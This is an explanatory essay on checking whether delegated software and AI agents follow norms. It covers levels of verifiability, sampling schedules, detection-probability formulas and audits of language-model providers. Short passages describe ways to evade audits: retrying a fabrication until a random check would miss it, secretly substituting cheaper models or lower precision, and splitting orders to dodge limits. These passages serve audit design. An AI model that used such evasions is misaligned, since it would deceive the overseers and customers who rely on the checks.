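# Checking whether delegated agents follow norms, at random or when resources allow

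## Norms, delegated agents and the cost of checking

Norm enforcement means checking whether agents follow the rules that apply to them and responding when they do not. Economists and lawyers study it among people and firms, and computer scientists study it in multi-agent systems, where many independent programs interact. Checking whether an act complied with a rule takes time, and enforcers in all these settings usually face far more acts than they have time to check. One response is to check only some acts, either at random or whenever capacity is free. *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, a 2004 set of guidelines by Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, recommended both methods for software agents when a machine could establish a violation but would need too many resources to do so at any moment. It compared random checks to security checks of passengers at airports.

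A norm, in the sense that matters here, is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids an action or a state, and that an agent is able to break. A violation is an action or state that breaks it. A delegated agent is a person or program that acts on another's behalf with some freedom in how it acts. The enforcer is whoever must detect violations and respond to them, which may be the person who handed over the task, an auditor or another program. A check is one act of establishing whether a given action or state complied with a norm, and a sanction is the loss that the enforcer imposes on an agent found in violation. Permissions fit this scheme awkwardly. As Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, observe, an agent cannot violate a permission, so it is obligations and prohibitions that give an enforcer something to check. (A permission reserved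 for one group does, in practice, forbid the same act to everyone else.)

### What checking costs

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that someone who delegates a task also transfers authority and assigns responsibility, and that accountability for the outcome comes with these. Companies already delegate purchasing to software on such terms. Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that a company using Amazon's AWS Marketplace can give an AI agent a budget and rules for choosing which software to buy.

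Much of the benefit of delegating to an agent comes from not having to watch it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people supervise its coding agent, based on millions of interactions. The longest sessions without supervision ran to more than forty minutes. Experienced users moved towards approving actions automatically instead of checking each step, but they also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual.

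Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that verification still takes work when nobody supervises an agent step by step. Someone has to fix the scope of the agent's authority beforehand, keep enough evidence while it acts, and afterwards validate the result and repair any damage. To see how well developers document these controls, they reviewed 63 public papers, technical documents and governance texts about AI agents. Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37, the points at which someone could stop it in 6, and the independence of whoever validated the work in 4. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and the sample covers only what developers publish, so it cannot establish how many controls exist out of public view. It does suggest that writers on agents pay more attention to keeping records than to who examines them.

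Examining records can use more resources than the delegation saves. Tomašev and colleagues count verification as part of the overhead of delegating, along with negotiation and drawing up the contract, and conclude that this overhead may exceed the value of short, routine and low-stakes tasks. The person who decides whether to check may also weigh effort and results differently from the organisation that bears the consequences. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and check the output, or delegate it without checking. In its illustrative values, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker. If doing the task by hand takes this worker 2.5 units of effort, unchecked delegation loses 0.10 × 14 = 1.4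 units in expected results and saves 2.5 in effort, a net gain of 1.1. The employer values the difference between success and failure at 26 units but counts only 30% of the worker's effort, so it loses 2.6, saves 0.75, and ends up 1.85 units worse off.

The worker in this model checks only if the expected benefit is worth the effort, which depends on how good the worker is at spotting errors. Below a certain level of skill, even a little checking takes more effort than its expected benefit justifies, so a rational worker does none. Two workers of nearly equal skill may therefore behave quite differently if they fall on opposite sides of this threshold. The effort of checking is enough to produce this result, without assuming that workers are lazy or overconfident.

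Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the problem to grow. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much more slowly. Eventually each firm, acting on its own, finds it rational to deploy agents without verification. The argument is theoretical and assumes that people do the verifying. Using AI to check AI would relax that assumption, though Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots. The assumption seems too strong for rules that a database lookup can settle, such as a requirement that suppliers be on an approved list. It is more plausible for rules that take judgement to apply, which are also the rules an enforcer is most likely to lack time to check.

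### Preventing violations and detecting them

An enforcer who could make violations impossible would not need to check for them. Some platforms do this for some of what agents do. AMELI, a system for running online institutions such as electronic auction houses, lets each outside agent communicate with the institution and other agents only through a "governor", a program that passes on the messages the protocol allows at that point and blocks the rest. A company can similarly have its payment system refuse any order above a fixed sum.

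Prevention of this sort works where the forbidden act has to pass through a control that can detect it. Many norms do not meet that condition. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which treats delegation as a contractual relation between a human and an agent, notes that it is difficult to constrain everything an agent might do and easier to constrain its access to resources. For example, access can expire at a set time, apply only in one region, or require several people's approval. But an agent with valid access to a supplier's catalogue can still use it to buy the wrong thing.

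Tight constraints also take away some of the freedom that made the agent worth using. Aldewereld and colleagues criticised the electronic institutions of their day for relying mostly on constraints, which left agents little autonomy. They proposed letting agents break norms, then detecting the violations and reacting to them. An occasional violation may even benefit the system as a whole, for example when a rule fits a case badly.

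The more basic reason for relying on detection is lack of control. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues assume that an outside agent is a black box, whose internal state the enforcer can neither observe nor change. Such an enforcer cannot keep a forbidden action out of the agent's plans or put an obligatory one into them. Prevention, they conclude, requires full control over the agent that the norm addresses, and an enforcer without it has to define violations and handle them as they occur. (The governors in AMELI are consistent with this if "control" includes control over every channel through which the agent can act.)

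The assumption holds only partly for agents built on language models. A company that runs its own model may be able to inspect the agent's internal states and read its written reasoning, which Tomašev and colleagues call white-box monitoring. A company that buys the agent as a service often sees only inputs, outputs and effects. Tomašev and colleagues also caution that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process that produced its action. Access to the internals gives the enforcer more evidence for a check, but reading the reasoning takes time, so the enforcer must still decide which actions to check.

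### Noticing, detecting and responding

Enforcement by detection has three steps: noticing that a norm applies, detecting a violation, and responding to it. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues' guidelines treat each step as a separate process, and the three can require very different amounts of resources.

Most norms are conditional, so an enforcer has to notice when a norm begins to apply and know how long the agent has to comply. In one example in the guidelines, an organ allocator must assign a donated heart to a recipient within six hours of its removal. The obligation starts when surgeons remove the heart, but leaving the heart unassigned is not a violation until the six hours have passed. A check before then could establish only that the norm was in force.

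Software can reduce the work of detecting actions that may need checking. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum (2004), in *Implementing Norms in Multiagent Systems*, proposed that the enforcer register certain actions on a "black list" and that the platform raise an alarm whenever an agent starts, performs or completes one of them. The alarm doesn't establish whether the action was legal, so the enforcer still has to check. If checking is slow, a good alarm system mainly produces a long, accurate list of actions waiting to be checked.

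A response to a violation can include both a sanction, aimed at the agent, and a repair, aimed at the resulting state of affairs. The guidelines illustrate the difference with a norm that forbids an allocator from assigning an organ before making sure that it is compatible with the recipient. If the allocator does so anyway, the enforcer sanctions it by reporting the violation to the board. To repair the situation, the enforcer halts the assignment, logs the incident and lets the assignment resume once someone has tested compatibility. This repair is possible because the alarm goes off as the assignment begins. A check made a week later might come too late for any repair, even if it supported the same sanction.

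Enforcers can also fail in their duties. Aldewereld and colleagues describe an institution that forbids smoking and obliges an enforcing agent to deduct 50 credits from anyone who smokes. They add that the institution can have a further rule to detect violations on which the enforcing agent did not act. In principle, an institution could keep adding such rules indefinitely, but each would require more checks.

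### Who is bound, who acts and who answers for it

When people act for themselves, the person a norm applies to is also the one who acts and takes the blame. Delegation separates these roles. *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2016) distinguishes the addressees of a norm, to whom it applies, from the actors, who carry it out, and the responsibles, who must see that it is upheld and face the sanction if it is not. The paper's first example is compulsory schooling. Children under 16 are the law's addressees and must attend school, but their parents answer for it if they stay away. In another example, a removal company contracted to move the contents of a house lacks the special provisions needed to move the piano, so it gives that job to a subcontractor. The company remains both the addressee and the responsible party, while the subcontractor is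 the actor.

Purchasing by software resembles the piano case. A company's purchasing rules apply to its purchasing department, but a program places the orders and a manager answers for them. The enforcer has to check what the program did, but would fine the department, or the program's vendor if the contract provides for that. Whether the fine changes the program's behaviour depends on whether those who pay it can alter the program and do so.

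Longer delegation chains make checking harder. If one agent delegates to a second, which passes part of the job to a third, the first agent may have no contract with the third and no way to see its work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the second agent monitor the third and send the first a signed report. The first agent would then check how well the second monitors, and would need some reason to trust it, such as certification by an outside party.

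### A purchasing agent with 1,000 orders a day

Suppose a company's purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a day, and a norm requires it to buy each item from the cheapest approved supplier that can deliver on time. The payment system can enforce a spending limit, but it cannot check whether a cheaper supplier was available. An employee has to do that by opening the order, looking up what the other suppliers were offering at the time and comparing delivery dates. If this takes 6 minutes per order, checking a day's orders would take 100 hours, which is more than twelve people can do in an eight-hour day. If an employee could have placed each order by hand in 6 minutes, checking every order would use up all the labour that the agent saves.

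The enforcer in this company has 5 hours a day for the task, enough for 50 checks. The checking rate, written *p*, is the probability that the enforcer checks a given order, and here

*p* = 50 / 1,000 = 0.05, or 5%,

provided that every order has the same chance of selection. An enforcer who always took the first 50 orders of the morning would do the same amount of work, but the rate would be 100% for those orders and zero for the rest.

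The enforcer can use the 5 hours in several ways. Under random verification, it randomly selects which orders to check. Under resource-permitting verification, it checks only when it has spare capacity, for instance when there is less other work. Under periodic verification, it checks at fixed intervals, such as every night.

How well any of these works depends on whether the enforcer wants to detect violations, deter them, or both. Detection depends on how many bad orders the enforcer finds among those already placed, and whether they can still be cancelled. Deterrence concerns future orders, and works only if the prospect of a check and a sanction changes what the agent, or whoever controls it, chooses to do. Checks that nobody knows about can uncover violations without discouraging any, while well-publicised checks may uncover few because they discourage violations. If the enforcer's 50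 checks find no violations on a particular day, the agent may have complied throughout, or it may have overpaid on some of the other 950 orders.

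## Five levels of verifiability and the check each one allows

The purchasing company can check only 5% of its orders because each check takes six minutes. If a program could do each check in one second, it would get through all 1,000 orders in about 17 minutes, and the enforcer would have no reason to sample. In their 2004 guidelines, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues therefore base the method and timing of a check on its difficulty. They distinguish five levels of difficulty and recommend random, periodic or resource-permitting verification at only one.

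### Whether a check is possible and whether it is cheap

The classification rests on two properties of a check. A check is verifiable if a machine could carry it out on the institution's behalf, given enough time and resources. It is "computational" if a machine can do so at any moment, quickly and with few resources. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues introduce the problem with a police officer who should not hold more sensitive information than an investigation needs. This norm is easy to state, but someone has to determine when the officer has too much information.

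*Monitoring norms*, a survey of the field by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, draws the same distinction. An enforcer may be unable to verify a norm because it cannot observe the relevant acts or because the computation is too hard, and faster computers help only with the second problem.

Both properties apply to individual checks, and one norm may need several. The enforcer may have to check whether the norm applied, whether the agent did what the norm required, and whether a deadline had passed. For the purchasing rule, finding the price paid takes seconds, while finding out which other suppliers could have delivered on time takes most of the six minutes. The hardest check usually determines how the enforcer can handle the norm.

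Checks differ in whether they are possible and, if so, whether they take few or many resources, which gives three kinds. The guidelines get five levels by dividing the checks that take many resources according to whether extra machinery could reduce the resources needed, and the impossible ones according to whether someone outside the system could do them. The table gives an example purchasing rule for each level.

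| Level | A purchasing rule at this level | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to verify at any moment | Spend no more than a fixed sum on one order | Check every time |
| Cheap to verify with extra machinery | Obtain a competing quote before ordering | Add the machinery, then check through it |
| Verifiable, but too expensive to check at any moment | Buy from the cheapest approved supplier that can deliver on time | Delay the check |
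| Verifiable only by someone with other information | Send back faulty goods | Pass the check to that person |
| Observable only indirectly | Ignore suppliers' advertising when choosing | Find an observable substitute |

### Cheap checks and added machinery

The guidelines use access rights as their example of a check that needs few resources. A user may appoint a regular user of a police register only if they have "full control" of that register themselves. Any platform open to outside agents already needs an authorisation system for security, so looking up an access level adds almost no work, and the enforcer can do it for every appointment. Such a check is often fast enough to run before the act, in which case the platform can refuse an appointment that breaks the rule.

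Other checks are slow only because nobody has stored the evidence in a convenient form. In one example, a buyer in an electronic auction house must place at least one bid before leaving. If the only evidence is the log of every auction round, the enforcer has to search it each time a buyer leaves. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues suggest that the platform keep a list of each buyer's bids, or just a marker that changes from "no" to "yes" at the first bid. In an auction house with 200 rounds a day and 500 logged messages per round, a single lookup would then replace a search of up to 100,000 entries, though the platform would have to make a small update whenever someone bids.

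A counter can do the same job for a norm that sets a maximum. In *Implementing Norms that Govern Non-Dialogical Actions*, da Silva uses one in a simplified football match where a coach may substitute no more than three players. The enforcer reads the current count instead of going back through the match.

The guidelines also include two general mechanisms among the extra resources. One is the action alarm, which goes off when an agent is about to start, is performing or has completed an action on the black list. With the alarm, the enforcer doesn't have to watch every agent continuously, but it covers only actions in the institution's ontology, a formal vocabulary that specifies how the platform monitors each action. When people act through a screen, designers can put the alarm in the interface. For example, anyone who enters data about a suspect in the police register must also enter the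 source. All users enter such data through a special form, so the form can alert the enforcer when someone submits it.

The other mechanism, the clock trigger, deals with deadlines. Without it, an enforcer would have to keep looking at the clock to notice at once that a deadline has passed. Looking once a second would mean 21,600 checks for the donated heart that an allocator must assign within six hours. The trigger sends one signal when the six hours are up, and the enforcer then checks once whether the allocator has assigned the heart.

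A clock trigger only works for a norm that has a deadline. Aldewereld and colleagues point out that if a norm obliges an agent to do something after a certain time but sets no deadline, the agent can never violate it, because it may still act later. They suggest adding a final deadline, usually the moment the institution closes.

Enforcers do not always have to build such mechanisms from scratch. Dastani and colleagues describe database rules that respond to an update by checking whether it may have violated a constraint and, if so, notifying the program that manages constraints. Common database systems include triggers that work in much the same way.

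### Delaying expensive checks

Some checks still require too many resources to do at any moment. For these, the guidelines recommend delaying verification and doing "a sort of 'garbage collection'". In programming, a garbage collector runs from time to time and frees memory that a program no longer uses, so the program doesn't have to do so after every step. An enforcer can similarly let actions go ahead and look for violations later.

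Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose verifying when resources permit, periodically, or at random, as airports do. A random check can select either actions or agents. If 20 purchasing agents each placed 50 of the company's 1,000 orders, the company could check 50 orders drawn at random from the day's list, or pick one agent at random and check all 50 of that agent's orders.

The guidelines give no example of a norm at this level, but the purchasing rule fits. An employee does the checking, but a program could in principle read the same records, so the obstacle is cost rather than missing information.

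The garbage-collection analogy fits random checks less well, because a garbage collector works late but is meant to clear up everything, whereas an enforcer that samples never looks at most actions. Delay is enough when the enforcer has enough capacity overall but has it at the wrong times, as with computers that stand idle at night. The purchasing company needs 100 hours to check one day's orders and has 5. If it merely postponed the other 950 checks each day, after 20 working days it would have a backlog of 19,000 orders, which would take 1,900 hours to check. It has to leave most orders permanently unchecked and choose which ones to examine. Scheduling checks at night doesn't determine whether they cover all of the day's orders or only some.

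Checking at random or when resources allow is of little use for norms that are easy to verify, because it would miss violations that the enforcer could have found with almost no effort. It also doesn't help an enforcer who lacks the information to judge a case, since looking at more cases doesn't supply that information.

### When machinery costs less than sampling

Whether a norm needs sampling depends partly on what the enforcer is willing to build. Suppose the company changes its purchasing system to save, with every order, the price and delivery date each approved supplier was offering at the time. A program could then compare the offers instantly, and the purchasing rule would move from the norms that take too much work to check at any moment to those that extra machinery makes easy to check.

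Assume that this system costs $60,000 to build and $40 per working day to run, and that the employee who checks orders costs $40 an hour. Sampling for 5 hours costs $200 a day, so the new system saves $160 a day and pays for itself after

60,000 / (200 − 40) = 375 working days,

or about a year and a half. More generally, if building costs *B*, sampling costs *s* a day and the finished system costs *m* a day to run, building is cheaper when the norm will stay in use for more than *B* / (*s* − *m*) days. If *m* is as high as *s*, the system never pays for itself through lower checking costs alone.

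The comparison so far leaves out how many orders each method checks. Over three years of 250 working days, sampling costs $150,000 and covers 37,500 orders, or $4 per order. The system costs $90,000 and covers 750,000 orders, or 12 cents per order. If 20 of the 1,000 daily orders break the rule, a random sample of 50 will contain one of them on average, whereas the system can flag all 20. If catching a bad order saves the company $10, the 19 extra catches save $190 a day, and the payback time falls to 60,000 / (160 + 190), or about 171 working days.

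A change in the rule can alter this calculation. If the company exempts suppliers with long-term contracts, an employee can apply the exception the next morning, while the program may need rewriting. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues describe a similar problem with the Dutch regulations on police registers. One provision requires the system to log automated retrievals of data, and another exempts retrievals that result from a linkage on which someone has written a report. A programmer can merge the two into a single condition that a machine can evaluate without resolving a conflict between them. But the merged condition no longer matches either provision, so later amendments are hard to incorporate. For laws that change often, they propose storing each provision separately and having software generate the merged condition. An enforcer who expects frequent changes should count the cost of this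 flexibility as part of *B*.

The company could also build a simpler tool, a screen that displays the competing offers beside each order. The employee might then need one minute per check instead of six, so five hours would cover 300 checks and raise the checking rate from 5% to 30%. The company would still be sampling, but it might get most of the benefit at a fraction of the $60,000 cost.

### Checks that need someone else's information

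An administrator of the police register must correct incorrect data. The system can record whether the administrator changed an entry, but it cannot determine whether the entry was wrong without another source of information. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues class such a norm as observable but not decidable by the system. The system should therefore pass the check to someone who has the information to decide. They add that the system should pass on only the checks it cannot perform itself.

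The system may be able to do part of the work by logging every complaint about an entry and listing those that led to no correction. A person would then only have to judge whether the complaints were justified. To find errors that nobody had noticed, someone would have to compare entries with the original documents, and would probably have time for only a few. The guidelines do not discuss sampling at this level, but the people assigned the checks may need it as much as the system does.

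### Replacing a norm that the enforcer cannot observe

The hardest norms to check concern things the system cannot observe at all, such as an agent's reasoning or a message that two auctioneers exchange over a hidden channel. For these, the guidelines recommend looking for other conditions or actions that reveal a violation indirectly. Sometimes the inference is certain, as when a car covers a mile in 50 seconds. Its average speed was 72 mph, so it must have exceeded a 60 mph limit at some point, even if nobody saw it speeding.

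The guidelines do not explain how to find a good substitute. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) developed a systematic method for finding one. They call a monitor imperfect for a norm if its observations do not always settle whether agents complied. Their method replaces the norm with an approximation that refers only to what the monitor can observe. Anyone who breaks the approximation also breaks the original norm.

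They illustrate it with a ring road where cars may not exceed 60 mph between two points. Cars in the example travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph. The camera registers only whether a car is going faster than 70, so it cannot distinguish a law-abiding driver at 60 from a speeding one at 70. Any car it registers is certainly speeding, so the best approximation forbids driving at 80 and ignores driving at 70.

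Write Viol(*n*) for the set of all possible courses of events in which an agent violates norm *n*. A norm *n*′ that the monitor can fully check is an approximation of *n* if

Viol(*n*′) ⊆ Viol(*n*),

which means that every violation of the new norm is also a violation of the old one. It is optimal if no other approximation catches a violation that *n*′ misses.

To construct it, Alechina and colleagues divide a norm into the condition that activates it, the state that it requires or forbids, and the deadline that ends it. The monitor's yes-or-no observations sort all possible situations into groups, and the monitor cannot tell apart the situations within a group. The approximation resolves every doubt in the agent's favour. Approximate prohibitions and obligations both start only when the original has certainly started. An approximate prohibition forbids only those groups in which every situation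 breaks the original, and it ends as soon as the deadline may have arrived. An agent fulfils an approximate obligation by reaching any situation that might fulfil the original, and the deadline takes effect only when it has certainly arrived.

The computation can be heavy because *k* observations can produce up to 2^*k* groups, which is 1,024 groups for 10 observations and more than a billion for 30. Alechina and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. However, the enforcer can do the computation once, before monitoring begins, and reuse the result as long as the norm and the monitor stay the same.

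The method avoids false accusations by letting some violations go undetected, and these are always of the same kind. A driver at 70 breaks the original norm but not the approximation, so checking more cars doesn't help. With random verification, any violation that a check would recognise has some chance of being detected. Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms are actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. Drivers on the ring road who know this can drive at 70 without being caught.

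Even the protection against false accusations depends on correct assumptions about how observable facts relate to the norm. Alechina and colleagues mention a university that requires lecturers to return feedback to students by a deadline. Software can hardly judge whether feedback is adequate, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text on each part of the work. A lecturer could pass this check with empty phrases, and the software would miss the violation. It would also wrongly report a lecturer who gave excellent feedback in conversation, because its designers had assumed that all proper feedback is written.

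Sometimes no useful approximation exists. If the camera could not distinguish any of the three speeds, the best approximation would forbid nothing. Secret agreements between auctioneers may be a similar case, because honest auctioneers could produce almost any suspicious-looking pattern of prices. The looser 2004 guideline would allow the enforcer to use such patterns as evidence, but the enforcer would then have to accept some false accusations or treat a suspicious pattern only as a reason to investigate further.

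The alternative to weakening a norm is to pay for better observation. Alechina and colleagues compare a few accurate speed cameras with many cheaper, less accurate ones. The accurate cameras in effect forbid speeding only near them, while the cheaper ones cover more of the road but require a different speed threshold. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, by Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, treats the choice as a budgeting problem in which each possible monitor has a price and reveals only part of what happens.

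Approximation can also help with norms that can be checked but take a lot of work to check. Suppose some approved suppliers guarantee next-day delivery and publish their prices. For any order that was not needed the same day, a program could test whether one of these suppliers was offering the item for less than the agent paid. If so, the agent certainly broke the purchasing rule. The company could run this test on all 1,000 orders and use its 50 manual checks on orders that pass, because a cheaper supplier without a next-day guarantee might still have delivered those on time.

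### What the guidelines leave open

A designer who follows the 2004 guidelines will know which norms to check at random or with a delay, but not how often. The guidelines recommend describing each norm by its condition, the circumstances that violate it, a mechanism for detecting violations, a sanction and a repair. This description does not include a checking rate, so a designer could check 5 orders a day or 500 and still follow the guidelines.

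The guidelines also do not explain how to choose among the three schedules. The purchasing company could check 50 orders in a nightly run, when an employee has time, or by random draw, and each method might find quite different violations. The guidelines assume that agents sometimes break norms, but do not address whether an agent, or the person who controls it, would do so less often if the checking rate rose or the schedule became harder to predict.

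Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013) observed in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that monitoring everything may be infeasible in very large systems. They suggested that a guarantee of detecting violations with some probability may be more appropriate, which may affect the design of sanctions. In 2018, Dastani and colleagues still listed such guarantees among the open challenges. They also found that most designs for norm-governed systems treated the monitor as an abstract component that developers seldom built.

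## How likely a random check is to find a violation

If an enforcer draws checks at random, the probability of detecting a violation follows from a short calculation. Suppose a fraction *f* of actions violate the norm, and a check of a violating action recognises the violation with probability *d*, the hit rate. A random check succeeds only if it lands on a violating action and also recognises the violation, which happens with probability *fd*. It finds nothing with probability 1 − *fd*, and *n* independent checks all find nothing with probability (1 − *fd*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

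1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*.

Suppose 10 of the purchasing company's 1,000 daily orders break the rule, so *f* is 1%. If the employee recognises every violation they examine, 50 checks have a 39.5% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of finding at least one. If the employee recognises only 80% of the violations they examine, the chance falls to 33.1%.

Food and plant inspectors plan their work in the same way. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) derives the formula for when the hit rate is perfect in *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (FSIS, 2020). The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty against the spread of plant pests, includes the hit rate in its standard, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (IPPC, 2016). The standard advises inspectors not to assume a hit rate of 100%, because some infected plants show no symptoms and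 people make mistakes.

The formula allows the same order to come up twice. An enforcer who never checks an order twice does slightly better. If *b* of *N* orders are bad and the hit rate is perfect, the exact chance of finding at least one is

1 − (*N* − *b*)/*N* × (*N* − *b* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *b* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1).

In the example, the first order drawn is honest with probability 990/1,000, the second with probability 989/999 if the first was honest, and so on for 50 draws. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 59.7% chance that all 50 orders are honest, so the chance of finding at least one bad order is 40.3%. This assumes that a check always recognizes a bad order. If checks recognize only a fraction *d* of the bad orders they examine, the IPPC standard multiplies the number of bad units by *d* and rounds down. With *d* at 80%, the 10 bad orders count as 8, and the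 chance of finding at least one falls to about 34%.

Both versions assume that a single action can reveal a violation, which isn't true when, for example, an agent splits a large order to stay under a spending limit. They also take *f* as given, though an agent that expects checks might violate less.

### One violation or many

The same calculation gives an agent's chance of being caught. With a checking rate of *p* and a hit rate of *d*, the enforcer catches any one violating order with probability *pd*, and catches at least one of an agent's *b* violating orders with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*b*. If *p* is 5% and the hit rate is perfect, an agent that places ten violating orders again has a 40% chance of being caught, compared with 5% for an agent that places one.

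Honest orders placed before or after a single bad one don't change that 5% chance. Over 20 working days the company makes 1,000 checks instead of 50, but it draws them from 20,000 orders instead of 1,000. An agent that places one bad order every day has a 64% chance of getting caught within 20 days and a 95% chance within 59.

The same arithmetic applies when auditors of AI systems check a single computation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divide the work of producing one language-model response into parts, 163 for the model Llama-2-70B. The computer running the model first commits cryptographically to the intermediate results between all the parts, so that it cannot alter them later. The auditor then checks the first and last parts and three of the other 161, drawn at random. If exactly one of those 161 is false, the draw includes it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. Reaching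 95% would take 160 audits of the same falsification, each with a new random draw.

Widespread violations are much easier to find. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks on the training and running of proprietary models, gives an example in which an adversary has corrupted 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation. Checking ten blocks gives about a 65% chance of finding a corrupted block.

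If the company draws one of 20 agents at random and checks all 50 of its orders, the chance of finding a violation depends on how the ten bad orders are distributed. If one agent placed all ten, the chance is 1/20, or 5%. If ten agents placed one each, it is 50%. Checking 50 orders drawn at random from the whole day's list gives a 40% chance in both cases. Both methods find half a bad order a day on average, but checking by agent may find ten at once or none for weeks.

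The formulas also require that the agent cannot influence which parts are randomly selected for checking. Lim and Yong warn that if the selection depended only on the worker's own commitments, the worker could fabricate a result, see which parts the auditor would check, and try again until the check would miss the fabrication. On GPT-2, a small early language model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

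### Why total volume hardly matters

An enforcer who wants a 95% chance of finding a violation can solve the first formula for *n*:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *fd*) ≈ 3 / (*fd*).

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *fd*) is close to −*fd* when *fd* is small. In other words, the sample should be large enough for the enforcer to expect three detections on average. The IPPC standard gives these sample sizes for large consignments:

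| Hit rate | 5% of units in violation | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 80% | 74 | 373 | 3,744 |
| 50% | 119 | 598 | 5,990 |
| 10% | 598 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

If either the hit rate or the violation rate halves, the enforcer needs about twice as many checks to find a violation. A quicker but less careful check may therefore be worthwhile if it takes less than half as long and misses only half the violations.

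The total number of actions does not appear in the formula. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, compare sampling to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand. A handful is enough whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach, provided the proportion of black grains is the same. The total matters only when the sample is a large part of it. The IPPC standard requires 95 checks in a consignment of 100 units, 258 in 1,000, 294 in 10,000 and 298 in 200,000 or more to find a 1% violation rate with 95% confidence, assuming no check misses a violation.

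A rule to check a fixed percentage leads to too few checks when volume is small and more than necessary when it is large. The IPPC standard gives the example of a 2% sample where one unit in ten is bad. In a consignment of 100, inspectors check two units and have a 19% chance of finding a bad one. In a consignment of 3,000, they check 60 and have a 99.8% chance, although 29 checks would give a 95% chance.

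Sampling saves the most work when volume is large and violations make up a steady share of it, and much less when the number of violations stays the same as volume grows. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten bad units, inspectors have to check 258 units out of 1,000 or 2,588 out of 10,000, about 26% in each case. If there is only one bad unit, they have to check 95% of the total.

The enforcer does not know *f* beforehand, so it has to decide the smallest amount of violation it needs to be able to find. Aslam and colleagues derive this amount for elections from the margin of victory. Suppose a candidate wins by 1% in a county with 400 precincts of equal size, and a cheat would not dare to change more than 20% of the votes in any precinct. Moving 20% of a precinct's votes from one candidate to the other changes the margin there by 40%, so reversing the result takes at least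 1/40 of the precincts, or 10. Auditors who check 103 precincts at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 10. They might miss fraud in only two precincts, but that would be too little to change the winner.

### Auditing language-model providers

A dishonest language model provider would gain little by cheating on only a few of the enormous number of queries it answers. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *IMMACULATE*, a system for auditing providers whose customers cannot see which model is running. The system looks for three kinds of cheating: substituting a cheaper model, running the advertised model at lower numerical precision, and billing for more tokens (the units of text on which prices are based) than the model used.

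The auditor sends queries that look like any customer's. The provider returns each answer with a cryptographic commitment to the scores the model used to choose its tokens. The auditor asks for a proof only after receiving this commitment. The provider must then rerun the query on a full-precision version of the advertised model and prove how far the original scores are from the recomputed ones, without revealing the model. Small differences are normal because the hardware does not round numbers identically on every run. The auditor flags an answer when too many of the differences are large.

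In the paper's example, a provider cheats on 10% of queries and a check detects only 1% of the dishonest answers. Each check then has a 0.1% chance of finding a violation, and the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Guo and colleagues measured higher detection rates on four models. Their checks detected between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers produced at reduced precision, depending on the model and the type of question. They tested model substitution on two of the models and detected between 42% and 99% of the substituted answers. If a provider cheats on 10% of queries, the lowest of these rates mean that an auditor needs about 2,300 checks to reach 95% for reduced precision and about 70 for substitution. Guo and colleagues did not test overbilling separately, but argue mathematically that it is a special case of substitution.

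Recording the scores and committing to them reduced the number of queries the provider could handle by 0.3% to 1.0%, but each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary answer. At 400 times, 3,000 proofs take as long as 1.2 million answers. That is about 0.1% of the daily work of a service that answers a billion queries a day, but 120 times the daily work of one that answers 10,000 a day.

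Allowing for false alarms makes the audit less likely to catch a cheating provider on any given day. Guo and colleagues estimate that the chance of flagging an honest answer is below 1 in 100,000. They extrapolated this figure from a statistical model because none of the honest answers in their tests triggered a flag. To protect honest providers, they allow up to three flags in 3,000 daily checks. A cheating provider with a 0.1% chance of a flag per check then fails the audit on only about 35% of days, compared with 95% if one flag were enough to fail. If it keeps cheating, the chance that it fails at least once reaches 95% after seven days.

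These results assume that the provider cannot recognise the auditor's queries and that it cheats on at least 10% of them. If it cheated on one query in 1,000 and the hit rate were 1%, the auditor would need about 300,000 checks. The 10% assumption is reasonable for a provider that wants to save computing costs, but much less so for one that wants to give a particular customer a bad answer.

### What a clean sample proves

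Most samples will be clean when violations are rare, so an enforcer needs to know what a clean sample rules out. With a perfect hit rate, *n* checks all come back clean with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest violation rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

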